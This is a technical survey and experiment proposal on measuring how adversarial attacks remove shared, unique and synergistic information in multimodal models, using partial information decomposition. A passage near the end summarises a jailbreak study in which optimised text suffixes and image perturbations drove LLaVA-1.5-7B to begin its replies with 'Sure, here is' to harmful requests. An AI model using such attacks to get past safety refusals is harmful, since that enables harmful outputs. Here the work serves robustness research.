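Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, describe the remaining freedom exactly. Take any solution, add δ bits to both R and S, and subtract δ bits from both U1 and U2. All three equations still hold. The only limit is that no part may become negative, which confines R to the range

max(0, I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y)) ≤ R ≤ min(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y))

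The lower end is the older overlap measure, R − S, or zero if that is negative. At the upper end, the less informative modality has no unique information.

The width of the range equals the smallest of I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y), I(X1;Y|X2) and I(X2;Y|X1). If one of these is zero, the range is a single value and all definitions without negative parts agree. This is why these definitions give the same answer for each of the three one-bit tasks.

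If the whole range for R after an attack lies below the range before it, R has fallen under every such definition. In the copying task, independently flipping 10% of the bits in each modality leaves R between 0.320 and 0.531 bits, so the attack has removed between 0.469 and 0.680 of the original bit.

### Two definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer start from the information that a modality provides about one particular label value y:

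I(y;Xi) = Σₓ p(x|y) · log₂( p(y|x) / p(y) )

In symbols, their redundancy is then

R = Σ_y p(y) · min( I(y;X1), I(y;X2) )

This formula compares how much information each modality provides but ignores what that information is about. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes the example that soon discredited it. Two modalities are independent random bits, and the label is the pair of them, so it has four possible values. Each modality provides one bit about every label value. The minimum is therefore one bit, so the formula gives R = 1, even though the two modalities describe different halves of the label.

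Bertschinger and colleagues avoid this by asking what someone could conclude without knowing which picture occurred with which sound. They keep the joint distribution of each modality with the label, p(x1,y) and p(x2,y), and consider every distribution q that matches both. The pairing of the two modalities is otherwise free. Let I_min be the smallest value of I_q(X1,X2;Y) in this set. Synergy is whatever the true pairing adds to it:

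S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I_min

The other parts follow from the three equations:

R = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I_min

U1 = I_min − I(X2;Y), and U2 = I_min − I(X1;Y)

When the label is the pair of bits, it determines both modalities, so they can be paired in only one way. I_min is then two bits, which gives R = 0, S = 0 and one unique bit in each modality.

Now suppose an attacker replaces modality 1 with a random bit unrelated to the label.

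| Definition | Inputs | R | U1 | U2 | S | U1 + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | Clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Williams and Beer | Attacked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | Attacked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first definition, the attack removes one bit of shared information and one bit of synergy. Under the second, there was no shared information before the attack, and the attack removes one bit of unique information. Under both definitions, the complementary information of modality 1 falls from one bit to zero.

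Another weakness of Bertschinger and colleagues' definition is that R depends only on how each modality separately relates to the label, so it can't show whether a joint attack makes both modalities fail on the same examples. In the copying task, R is 0.531 bits whether the attacker flips each modality on an independent 10% of examples or both on the same 10%. Only S differs, at 0.211 bits for independent flips and zero for simultaneous ones. At the lower end of the range, the independent flips instead give R = 0.320 bits and 0.211 unique bits in each modality. Two researchers could therefore analyze the same data and disagree about whether the attack created synergy or unique information.

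Neither reading is simply an error. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Of the 20 properties they examine, the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues satisfies 16, more than any other, but some critics argue that it overstates redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues computed redundancy under this definition for 800 random distributions. Its median position was at the very top of the permitted range with binary variables and 63% of the way up with three-valued variables. The definition therefore tends to give values of R and S near the highest that the data allow.

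### Estimators for whole datasets

Liang and colleagues adopted this definition and built two estimators for it. The first, called CVX, suits inputs with up to about 100 distinct values per modality and a similar number of labels. It works as follows:

1. Sort each modality's inputs or features into a small number of bins or clusters.
2. Count how often each combination of cluster 1, cluster 2 and label occurs, which gives a table of probabilities p(x1,x2,y).
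3. Search all tables with the same modality-label totals for the one that leaves the most uncertainty about the label given both modalities. Since the label's own entropy is fixed, this table also has the smallest joint information.
4. Put that minimum and the mutual informations of the original table into the formulas for R, U1, U2 and S.

The search in step 3 is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the global optimum. The result is exact for the table, but not necessarily for the original data, because clustering can discard information.

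The second estimator, BATCH, handles continuous inputs with many dimensions, for which a complete table would be impossibly large:

1. Train a separate classifier on each modality to estimate p(y|x1) and p(y|x2).
2. Draw a batch of m examples. For each label, two small networks assign a weight to every possible pairing of a first input with a second one, giving an array of m × m × (number of labels) entries.
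3. Rescale the rows and columns repeatedly until they match the predictions of the single-modality classifiers. This is Sinkhorn's algorithm.
4. Compute the overlap measure I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2) from the array, adjust the networks to raise it, and repeat with new batches. Its maximum is R.
5. Estimate the total information of the true pairs separately, and calculate the remaining parts.

Both estimators return averages over a dataset and reproduced the exact values for three tasks with binary inputs. For example, when the label is 1 only if both inputs are 1, R is 0.31 bits and S is 0.5 bits.

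Liang and colleagues also generated ten datasets from hidden variables, some common to both modalities and some specific to one. The estimators usually ranked the parts correctly, but they also assigned information to parts that should have had none. On the dataset meant to be purely synergistic, BATCH returned S = 0.15 and R = 0.11, and CVX returned 0.14 and 0.07. About a third of the measured information was therefore classed as shared, although the design included no shared information. Part of this may come from the definition rather than from estimation error, since independent inputs can have redundancy about a label, as the task with two binary inputs shows.

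The true amounts of shared and complementary information in real datasets are unknown, so three annotators rated ten examples from each of six datasets on a scale from 0 to 5. The part with the largest estimate also received the highest rating in four datasets and the second-highest in the other two, which concern humour and sarcasm. Agreement between the annotators was about 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, but it was near zero or negative for some ratings on the humour and sarcasm data.

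These checks do not establish the sizes of the parts. For AV-MNIST, the dataset of written and spoken digits, CVX gave R = 0.10 bits and a total of 1.18 bits, but Li and colleagues reached accuracies above 95% from either modality alone. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate. With ten equally common digits, it implies from their exact figures that R must be at least 2.6 bits under any definition without negative parts. The two groups may have used versions of the dataset with different amounts of noise, and clustering could also have discarded much of the information. The estimate of 0.10 bits describes a particular set of clusters, and a researcher should compare it with the accuracy of each modality alone before drawing conclusions.

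The values also depend on how the inputs are divided into sources. Liang and colleagues demonstrated this with points from two overlapping clouds in a plane, each labelled by its cloud. With horizontal and vertical position as the two modalities, redundancy and synergy peaked when the cloud centres lay on the diagonal. When the same points were described by angle and distance, redundancy was zero, though the total information was unchanged. Under all the measures that Liardi and colleagues review, an invertible transformation of one modality alone leaves the parts unchanged. Mixing the modalities, as a fusion layer does, changes them. Estimates are therefore easiest to interpret at the encoders' outputs, before fusion.

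### Predictions in place of labels

To study a model instead of its data, Liang and colleagues replace the true label with the model's prediction, then decompose the information the inputs provide about that prediction to see which parts the predictions depend on. Across their models, the performance lost when a modality was missing had a correlation of 0.8 with that modality's unique information. Some models lost a lot of performance even when the missing modality had little unique information. Where this unique information was at most 0.05, the loss had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy but only 0.01 with redundancy. This fits the idea that complementary information determines the harm from a missing modality, but the experiments did not test attacks.

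The method can completely miss faulty weighing. In the copying task, the decoder with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 always predicts the value of modality 1. On clean inputs, modality 2 has the same value, so the decomposition gives R = 1 bit and no unique information. If an attacker flips modality 1 every time, modality 2 is always the opposite of the prediction and still determines it, so R remains 1 bit although every answer is now wrong. Flipping modality 1 at random in 10% of examples exposes the dependence on modality 1, because R falls to 0.531 bits and U1 rises to 0.469 bits. A decomposition of predictions measures statistical association, so it needs a comparison in which the modalities vary separately.

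### When only single modalities have labels

Labels for complete pairs are sometimes unavailable. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) assumes labelled examples of each modality separately, plus unlabelled pairs. Under the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues, the labelled data determine R, U1 and U2, but synergy can only be bounded because it depends on the true pairing.

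One lower bound uses the association between the modalities:

S ≥ R − I(X1;X2) + min I_r(X1;X2|Y)

The minimum is taken over every distribution r that matches all the available data. Another lower bound is c · α − max(U1, U2), where α measures how much the best single-modality classifiers disagree and c is a constant that depends on the number of labels and the measure of disagreement. Disagreement beyond what unique information can account for must come from synergy. The upper bound is the largest total information that the available data allow, estimated with approximate algorithms, minus R, U1 and U2.

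The method returns dataset averages, with a range for synergy (S). The bounds were checked on synthetic and real datasets, with continuous inputs clustered first. Wen and colleagues note in their survey that the bounds predicted the performance of trained multi-modal models well. In an attack study, this range may be too wide to show a small change in synergy, so labelled pairs are preferable where they exist.

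### Single examples and learned decompositions

A dataset average can hide opposite changes in different examples. Wen and colleagues describe LSMI, which estimates the parts for each example. It matches the results of CVX and BATCH and runs orders of magnitude faster.

Some definitions also separate informative from misinformative contributions and allow negative parts. Liardi and colleagues attribute such definitions to Finn and Lizier and to Makkeh and colleagues. These definitions seem well suited to false evidence, but the result depends on which probabilities the researcher uses. If an attack always flips a bit, that bit is still perfectly informative under the attacked distribution, and it becomes misinformative only when evaluated with probabilities from clean data.

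Two methods from 2026 instead train a network to separate the parts. One of them, Decomposition-based Multimodal Interaction Learning (DMIL) by Yang and colleagues, divides each modality's features into a component that predicts the label by itself and a remainder that does not. It then splits the two predictive components into a redundant feature and two unique ones, and combines the remainders into a synergy feature. DMIL makes a separate prediction from each of these four features, and a gating network weights the predictions for each example.

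These weights, the method's output for each example, are shares of a prediction, not bits of information. To check them, Yang and colleagues used mixtures of synthetic examples whose labels depended on a known kind of information. On every mixture, DMIL was more accurate than ordinary joint training or a combination of single-modality models. They also counted examples that the full model got right and both single-modality models got wrong. On the visual question-answering dataset VQAv2, the share was 11.44% for DMIL and 9.48% for joint training. In one of two case studies, the synergy weight was 1 for a question that required both the image and the text. None of these checks compares the weights with known values of R, U1, U2 and S. The method's test on unfamiliar data used new classes, not adversarial inputs.

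*Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (Huang, Srivastava and Wang, 2026) uses four groups of hidden variables. One group influences both modalities and the label, two each influence the label and one modality, and the last influences both modalities but not the label. The last group is useful because it can absorb shared content that is irrelevant to the task. Invertible networks transform each encoder's features into a form that roughly fits a Gaussian model with this structure.

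On synthetic data, the model recovered the space of task-relevant variables with average correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. A harder test used pairs of artificial images with the same shape but independent textures. The shared variables alone predicted the shape with 93.6% accuracy. But the separation was far from complete, because the variables meant to be specific to each image also predicted the shape, with accuracies of 70.4% and 64.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

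Huang and colleagues say that their hidden variables do not correspond one-to-one to R, U1, U2 and S. To estimate these four quantities, they approximate Bertschinger and colleagues' minimisation by assuming that the two modalities are independent once the label is known. This underestimates R and S and overestimates U1 and U2.

*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) gives an exact formula for two modalities that avoids the search over distributions by making the same independence assumption. The assumption is risky for joint attacks, because an attacker who computes both perturbations from one loss can make the modalities fail together. If both copies in the copying task flip on the same 10% of examples, they remain identical, so neither can have unique information, but the formula gives R = 0.320, U1 = U2 = 0.211 and S = −0.211.

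Both learned methods train their own encoders, so their results describe a new model rather than one already in use. CVX and BATCH can work with features from an existing model.

### Cheaper substitutes

**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier trained on the output of a frozen encoder. Equal accuracy from probes on both encoders, even when high, indicates that the encoders hold equal amounts of information about the label, but not necessarily the same information. For example, when the label is a pair of independent bits and each modality has one of them, both probes reach 50% accuracy on four classes although their information does not overlap. Williams and Beer's formula conflates amount and content in the same way. A third probe on both encoders' outputs can help, because the three results indicate the possible range of R.

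Probes can also find information that the model does not use. Wen and colleagues describe a study by Billa of five speech and vision models that failed at tasks such as recognising emotions. Linear probes showed that the relevant information was still present after encoding, but the models' language decoders had failed to use it. Targeted fine-tuning fixed the problem. So if a probe still works after an attack, the encoder has not lost all the relevant information, but the model may still fail to reach the right answer.

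**Agreement between single-modality classifiers.** Two classifiers that always give the most common answer agree perfectly, though neither has learned anything from its input. An attack that pushes both modalities towards the same wrong label can also raise agreement while R falls, as with the agreement-based "redundancy" in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*.

Disagreement is just as ambiguous. In the paper on partly labelled data, Liang and colleagues report nearly equal disagreement for a medical dataset (0.13) and a sarcasm dataset (0.12). But synergy was 0.01 bits in the medical data, where one modality had most of the information, and 0.44 bits in the sarcasm data. They also warn that poorly trained classifiers can disagree for reasons unrelated to the data, and an attack can turn a good classifier into a poor one.

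Comparing predictions can still be useful for sorting examples. Wen and colleagues describe a sarcasm detector with an F1 score of about 89% on examples with redundant modalities and about 24% on examples where the sarcasm emerged from the combination of modalities. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of sarcastic examples found. A researcher could sort examples the same way to see whether an attack does more harm in one group, without estimating information in bits.

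**Features split into shared and specific parts.** Many networks have one branch for features common to both modalities and another for features specific to each. Training usually brings the common features closer together and discourages overlap between the branches. Without labels, the common branch learns shared content that may be irrelevant to the task. The specific branches may also retain shared information, as in the experiment with artificial images. Wen and colleagues point out that some of these methods cannot guarantee that a shared feature represents redundancy rather than synergy. A change in the common branch is therefore evidence about that branch but does not measure R.

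### Errors that attacks introduce

An estimator fitted on clean data can fail when an attack changes the inputs. BATCH, for example, relies on separately trained classifiers. Suppose an attacker flips 10% of the bits of modality 1 in the copying task. A classifier trained on clean data still predicts the label from each bit with certainty. If BATCH uses these predictions as constraints, its estimate of R stays at one bit when the correct value is 0.531, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that no shared information had been lost.

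Milder changes in the data can also distort the results. Wen and colleagues cite a study by Choi and colleagues of clinical data in which some modalities were missing. The estimated unique diagnostic information of chest X-rays fell from 5% to 1.8% after correction for the difference between training and deployment data. The correction gives more weight to under-represented examples, which is unlikely to work for adversarial inputs because they may have no counterpart in the clean data to reweight.

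Common neural estimators of mutual information compute lower bounds, and Wen and colleagues note that lowering such a bound does not guarantee that the mutual information itself falls. If an estimate drops after an attack, the attack may have removed information, or the estimator may be less able to detect it. Refitting the estimator and trying a more powerful one can help distinguish these two cases.

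Refitting on attacked data carries the opposite risk, because it can pick up labels leaked by the attack and count them as shared information. Suppose modality 2 contains the label and modality 1 is noise, so that U2 = 1 bit. An attacker who uses the true label to perturb modality 1 may leave a trace that reveals the label. If so, refitting gives R = 1 bit and U2 = 0, as if the attack had made the modalities redundant.

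Small samples cause errors too. A table with 100 clusters per modality and ten labels has 100,000 cells, and a test set of a few thousand attacked examples would leave most of them empty. Rare combinations of clusters then seem to identify the label by chance. This inflates the estimate of total information more than the estimates for each modality alone, and the excess tends to appear as synergy. Using equal numbers of clean and attacked examples makes the comparison fairer, but the bias may still differ if the attack spreads the inputs over more clusters.

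### Three or more modalities

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) notes that, for two modalities, the definition of Bertschinger and colleagues avoids the contradictions that appear in larger systems. Lyu and colleagues explain the problem with three modalities using an example in which the first two are independent random bits, the third is their exclusive-or, and the label consists of all three bits. Any two bits determine the third, so the total information is two bits.

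The first bit is available from modality 1 and also from modalities 2 and 3 together, so it counts as one bit shared between modality 1 and that pair. The same reasoning applies to the other two bits. The decomposition therefore has three one-bit parts, although the total is only two bits.

This contradiction follows from a few reasonable requirements, including that two independent modalities share no information about a label that consists of exactly those two modalities. Lyu and colleagues also prove that changing how the parts are added up cannot solve the problem in general. They construct a second system with the same parts but a total of three bits, so no formula can recover the total from the parts in both systems. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) offers a modified summation rule for the special case in which the label consists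 of the three modalities.

A definition can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. Williams and Beer's formula has no negative parts with any number of modalities, but it still tends to count equal amounts of information as the same information. For most attack studies, it is simpler to merge the modalities into two groups, one attacked and one clean. For example, if a model takes pictures, sound and text and the attack is on the sound, then sound is modality 1 and pictures and text together are modality 2. All the two-modality results apply to these groups, including the rule that any net loss at the input is complementary. However, the merged analysis cannot show whether the pictures or the text still contain the information lost from the sound.

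### Choosing a method

The most robust measurement for a single-modality attack is the change in I(X1;Y|X2), which requires no definition of redundancy. The other methods are useful for narrower questions.

| Purpose | Method | Needs | Returns | Main risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the net loss from an attack on one modality | I(X1;Y\|X2), with decoders refitted | Labelled pairs, clean and attacked | Dataset average | Traces of the true label |
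| Test whether R fell under any definition | Range described by Van Santen and colleagues | Three mutual informations | Upper and lower limits for R | Errors in the three estimates |
| Separate R, U1, U2 and S in data with few categories | CVX | Labelled pairs in up to about 100 clusters per modality | Dataset averages | Clusters that hide small changes |
| Separate the parts in high-dimensional features | BATCH | Labelled pairs and a classifier for each modality | Dataset averages | Classifiers fitted only on clean data |
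| Work without labelled pairs | Bounds for partly labelled data | Labels for each modality and unlabelled pairs | R, U1, U2 and a range for S | A range too wide to show a change |
| Compare individual examples | LSMI | Labelled pairs | Values for each example | Probabilities that no longer fit the inputs |
| Build a new model with separate parts | DMIL or the model of Huang and colleagues | Labelled pairs and training of new encoders | Weights or features for each example | Shared information in the specific parts |
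| Check what an encoder has retained | Probes | Labelled features | Accuracy or usable information | Information that the model does not use |
| Sort examples cheaply | Agreement between classifiers | A classifier for each modality | Agreement for each example | Agreement on the same wrong answer |
| Study three or more modalities | Attacked and clean groups | Labelled sets of all modalities | Two-modality results | No distinction within a group |

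## Setting up an experiment that can separate the answers

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* reports the experiment closest to a before-and-after measurement, using jailbreaks, which are attacks that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. For each of 200 harmful requests, the researchers optimised a 20-token addition to the text and a small perturbation of the image separately, keeping the other input clean each time. Both were meant to produce a reply beginning "Sure, here is". Used together, they succeeded 86.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model. The average "synergy" score was −0.31 under attack, compared with +0.42 on matched harmless inputs.

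The score is the paper's entropy-based substitute for the S of PID, so its drop may not mean that synergy collapsed. The score falls when the combined prediction becomes less certain or when the single-modality predictions become more certain, and steering each modality towards a fixed opening could easily make those more certain. The paper gives no matching averages for redundancy or unique information.

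No study appears to have measured all four parts before and after an attack, so the experiment below is a proposal. Its datasets and several of its controls come from published work.

### Data with known components

Trifeature is a collection of artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Wen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *InfMasking*, arrange the images in pairs and treat the two members of a pair as two modalities. Three questions about a pair then isolate three kinds of information:

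- **Shared:** both images have the same shape, and the task is to name it.
- **Unique:** the task is to name the texture of one particular image.
- **Synergy:** a fixed rule assigns a colour to every texture, and the task is to decide whether the texture of image 1 and the colour of image 2 obey it. Neither image alone is any help.

*SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) repeated these tests with a newer training method. Both papers freeze the trained model and fit a linear probe for each question. The table gives percentage accuracies on clean images.

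| Question | Guessing | Wen and colleagues | Yarici and AlRegib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (shared) | 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Texture (unique) | 10 | 90.6 | 90.2 |
| Texture and colour match (synergy) | 50 | 77.0 | 77.6 |

These percentages cannot be compared directly as amounts of information. By Fano's inequality, 90.6% accuracy on ten equally common textures implies at least 2.57 of the possible 3.32 bits, while 77.0% accuracy on a question with two equally common answers implies at least 0.22 of the possible 1 bit. A ten-point drop in accuracy lowers the first minimum by 0.58 bits and the second by 0.14.

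Yarici and AlRegib also use two models, one trained on pairs with matching shapes for the shared and unique questions, and another trained on pairs that obey the colour rule for the synergy question. An attack study needs one model that answers all three questions, so that a single perturbation can be scored on each. One way is to train it on pairs with matching shapes, half of which obey the colour rule, and to use the colour of image 1 as the unique attribute instead of its texture. The texture would no longer be unique, because the colour of image 2 would provide 0.74 bits about it, but the colour of image 1 plays no part in the rule.

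The second dataset, from *SynIB* (Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues, 2026), has an adjustable mixture of components. Each modality is a list of 32 numbers, divided into blocks for unique information, shared information, synergy and noise. The label is a fair coin flip. For each example, the program draws one type of information, encodes the label in that type's block, and fills the other blocks with noise. Unique information appears in one modality and shared information in both. For synergy, each modality gets a random bit, and the label is the exclusive-or of the two bits.

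In the main test, 45% of examples had information unique to modality 1, 45% had shared information and 10% had synergy. An ordinary fusion model was right on 94.4% of all test examples but only 50.1% of the synergy examples, which is chance. It had memorised the roughly 180 synergy examples in its training set without learning the rule. Kontras and colleagues' own training method penalises a model for staying confident when noise replaces part of one modality. This raised accuracy on synergy examples to 87–91%, depending on how they chose the part to replace.

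The share of examples of each type does not always equal the corresponding part of the decomposition. If the signals are free of error, modality 1 alone provides 0.90 bits in the main test, modality 2 alone provides 0.45 and the pair provides 1. Williams and Beer's definition and that of Bertschinger and colleagues then both give R = 0.45, U1 = 0.45, U2 = 0 and S = 0.10, as intended. If instead 30% of examples are unique to modality 1, 30% are unique to modality 2, 30% are shared and 10% are synergistic, each modality alone provides 0.6 bits. Both definitions then give R = 0.6, no unique information and S = 0.4. They count the modalities as redundant because both modalities are equally informative, even though the two are often informative about different examples. Kontras and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the share unique to modality 2 at zero when they vary the mixture. Scoring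 each type of example separately also avoids it and needs no definition of redundancy.

The 32-number lists are easier to analyze than the Trifeature images, because a researcher knows the rule that generates the lists and can calculate what an attacked input still reveals about the label. But results from the lists may not carry over to images. A Trifeature image has 150,528 values, and tiny changes to that many values add up to far more than tiny changes to 32, so an attack on the lists has to be larger relative to the signal.

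Natural datasets do not label the type of information each example depends on. Kontras and colleagues approximate the synergy examples by taking those that every single-modality model gets wrong. These make up 26.5% of the test set in Hateful Memes, a collection of images with captions, and 12.7% in a sarcasm dataset, but only 2.5%, or 17 examples, in a sentiment dataset. Some of these examples may be difficult or mislabelled rather than synergistic. Researchers using this method should form the groups on clean inputs and keep them fixed, because an attack changes which examples the single-modality models get wrong.

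### Several fusion designs

A result from one model may reflect its design, so the experiment needs at least three:

- **Additive fusion** scores each modality separately and adds the scores.
- **Concatenation** joins the two feature vectors and passes them through further layers.
- **Attention-based fusion** uses a transformer layer, in which features from one modality can change how the model processes the other.

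Additive fusion is a useful comparison because it has no interaction step that an attack could break. It cannot learn the exclusive-or. Let f and g be the scores for the two bits, and t the threshold for answering 1. To learn the exclusive-or, the model would need f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) to be below t, and f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) to be above it. Each pair of sums adds up to the same total, f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which would have to be both below and above 2t.

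Trained models show a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues decomposed the predictions of many fusion models and found averages of 0.37 for unique information and 0.21 for synergy. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a thesis that includes the same study, also reports an average of 0.41 for redundancy and notes that additive and element-wise fusion captured little synergy.

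A model that never learned to use synergy cannot lose it under attack. The ordinary fusion model in Kontras and colleagues' test would seem perfectly robust on synergy examples because its accuracy on them is already at chance. So before any attack, each model should score well above chance on every type of example its design can handle. If it does not, more synergy examples or a different training method may help.

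### Attacks of matched size

The researcher then uses PGD with many steps to attack modality 1 alone, modality 2 alone and both together. The attack should raise the loss for the model's predicted label, not the true one, to prevent label leaking.

There is more than one way to match the size of a joint attack to that of a single-modality attack. If each modality has n values, a single-modality attack with cap ε can change n values, and a joint attack with the same cap can change 2n. Halving the joint attack's cap equalises the sum of the absolute changes, while reducing it to 0.71ε equalises the sum of the squared changes. Joint attacks may look more harmful under one rule but not under another, so it is worth running them at both the full and the halved cap. Trifeature makes matching simpler because both modalities are images, so a given cap means the same for each.

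The experiment should also include two kinds of joint attack. The first optimises a perturbation for each modality while the other modality is clean, then combines the two, as in the jailbreak experiment. The second optimises both perturbations together, which makes it easier to get the modalities to fail on the same examples or support the same wrong answer. The difference in harm between the two attacks measures how much coordination helps the attacker.

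### Controls

The random-noise control matches the attack in size by adding or subtracting ε at random for every value. It is needed because some components may be fragile under any disturbance. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) associates redundancy with robustness and synergy with vulnerability to noise, although it studies groups of neurons, not modalities under attack. The one-bit tasks show the same tendency. If 10% of the bits in each modality flip independently, total information falls by 0.258 bits in the copying task but by 0.680 bits in the exclusive-or task, where a single flip in either modality reverses the answer. A large loss of synergy is therefore evidence that an attack targets synergy only if it exceeds the loss from noise.

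The removal test replaces the attacked modality with an uninformative input. Zeros are a poor choice because a model may treat them as evidence. Kontras and colleagues use noise with the same mean and variance as the features it replaces, which makes the input less unusual for the model.

**A modality from another example.** A swapped-in image is clean and realistic but belongs to the wrong pair, so it supplies false evidence without any adversarial pattern. *MSCR* (2026) uses the change in a model's prediction after such a swap as a proxy for the model's reliance on that modality. The paper warns that a swap can also disrupt useful interactions between modalities. A swap can even change the right answer. Kontras and colleagues use this effect in a dataset of acted emotions, for example by pairing a happy face with an angry voice and relabeling the clip as ironic. In the Trifeature synergy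 task, the researcher must likewise recompute the correct answer for each swapped pair.

The copying-task decoder with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 shows why all these conditions are useful. Under the controls, its accuracy is 100% when a neutral input replaces modality 1, 90% when random flips change modality 1 in 10% of examples, and 50% when a bit from a randomly chosen example replaces it. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker always flips modality 1.

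### Scores before and after

Every condition needs two kinds of score. Decoders refitted on that condition's data estimate how much information the encoders' outputs still hold. The original model, left unchanged, reveals how much of it the model still uses. The procedure is:

1. Train each model, check it on every type of example, and freeze it.
2. Apply every attack and control to one set of examples for fitting decoders and another for testing them.
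3. For each condition, refit one decoder on modality 1's features, one on modality 2's and one on both.
4. Estimate the three mutual informations and the four parts, using the methods from the previous section.
5. Record the frozen model's accuracy on each type of example.
6. Repeat everything with several newly trained models.

Repeating the training runs matters most for synergy. Wen and colleagues' 77.0% is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so two runs could differ by several points without any attack.

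For an attack on modality 1, the central measurement is the loss of complementary information. Kontras and colleagues give a formula for replacing X1 with any altered version X̃1:

H(Y|X̃1,X2) − H(Y|X1,X2) = I(X1;Y|X2) − I(X̃1;Y|X2)

They use it for inputs partly masked by noise, but it also holds for attacked inputs. If X̃1 is pure noise, the last term is zero and the loss equals U1 + S. Dividing the loss from the attack by the loss from removal therefore gives the fraction of complementary information that the attack destroyed. By this measure, an attack can never do more harm than removal, so if the frozen model does worse under attack than without the modality, the cause is false evidence.

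For the synergy task, a further check is whether a decoder that sees only the attacked image 1 scores above 50%. Yarici and AlRegib found that a linear probe on the single-modality features scored exactly 50% on this task, as the design intends. A higher score from the decoder would mean that the perturbation has added information from either the true label or image 2. If the information came from image 2, S can fall while U1 rises by the same amount. The fall in S would then look like damage, even though the pair has lost no information.

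### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. They describe an attack on modality 1, in bits.

| Quantity | Clean | Attacked | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −50% |
| U1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −75% |
| U2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +150% |
| S | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −67% |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −33% |
| U1 + S | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −71% |
| R + U2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

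R and U1 each lose 0.3 bits, but this is half of R's information and three quarters of U1's. The absolute loss better measures how much information the attack removes, while the relative loss better measures how vulnerable each part is. Because the choice of measure can change the conclusion, a study should report both, along with the clean values.

The 0.3 bits lost from R reappear in U2, because modality 2 still has them. The total therefore falls by only 0.5 bits, the 0.3 lost from U1 plus the 0.2 lost from S.

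The sum R + U2 can be used to check the estimates. It equals I(X2;Y), which an attack on modality 1 cannot change, and it is 0.8 bits both before and after the attack. If the estimated sum were 0.7 after the attack, the estimates would contain an error of at least 0.1 bits, and smaller changes in the individual terms would mean little. The check works at the inputs and at the outputs of separate encoders, but not after fusion, where the attack can affect every feature. It also does not apply to attacks on both modalities.

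Even with perfect estimates, the fall in R depends on how redundancy is defined. The clean values are I(X1;Y) = 1.0, I(X2;Y) = 0.8 and a total of 1.5, which allow any R from 0.3 to 0.8. The attacked values allow any R from 0.2 to 0.4. These ranges overlap, so the three mutual informations alone do not prove that R fell. U1 + S falls by 0.5 bits under every definition.

### Confounds

**Some attributes are more fragile than others.** Suppose shape is shared, texture is unique, and an attack does more harm to texture. Unique information may be more vulnerable, or fine textures may simply be easier to disturb than large shapes. To find out, the researcher has to exchange the roles and repeat the experiment. In this invented example, the numbers are drops in accuracy in percentage points:

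| Attribute | Drop when shared | Drop when unique |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 10 | 15 |
| Texture | 25 | 30 |

In the original design, shared shape and unique texture differ by 20 points. Comparing both designs shows that being unique adds only 5 of those points and being a texture adds 15. The synergy task also needs to be run with different attributes in its rule.

*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) applied identical attacks to the features of different modalities and found that some modalities were more vulnerable than others. The researcher should therefore also swap which modality holds the unique information.

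**The attack's objective can decide the result.** An attack that maximises errors in naming the shape will damage shape information, so that damage is not evidence that shared information is a natural weak point. The same applies to attacks that move an input towards a chosen target in the common embedding space, although the objective may not fully explain their outcome. *GapAttack* reports that, for the same similarity to the target, success also depended on where the attacked vector lay relative to the regions that different modalities occupy.

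The adjustable exclusive-or data largely avoid this problem because they have only one label and the type of information varies between examples. An ordinary attack on the loss therefore does not favour any component. For Trifeature, the attack could push the model's combined representation as far as possible from its clean value, with probes for the three questions fitted separately. This attack is not perfectly neutral, because an attribute that takes up more of the representation has more room to change, but exchanging the roles helps here as well.

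A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model withstands changes of up to 0.02 on synergy examples and up to 0.05 on shared ones. An attack capped at 0.03 seems to damage only synergy, but one capped at 0.06 damages both. The experiment should therefore cover a range of caps and also compare the components at equal attack success rates. A poor search for perturbations can also make the model look too robust. If the search is good, adding steps or random starting points should not change the result much, and a joint attack with a very large cap should succeed almost every time.

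### What each answer predicts

These predictions are for an attack on modality 1 while modality 2 is left clean. In each case, the attack has to do more harm than random noise of the same size.

| Candidate answer | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of complementary information | Errors occur on unique and synergy examples, and refitted decoders cannot correct them | Refitted decoders recover the right answers, or the errors are mostly on shared examples |
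| Shared content as the target | The shared attribute suffers most, whichever attribute that is | The same attribute suffers most in every role, or the unique attribute does |
| Faulty weighing | The model fails on shared examples that modality 2 alone would get right, and less weight on modality 1 corrects it | The model remains right on shared examples |
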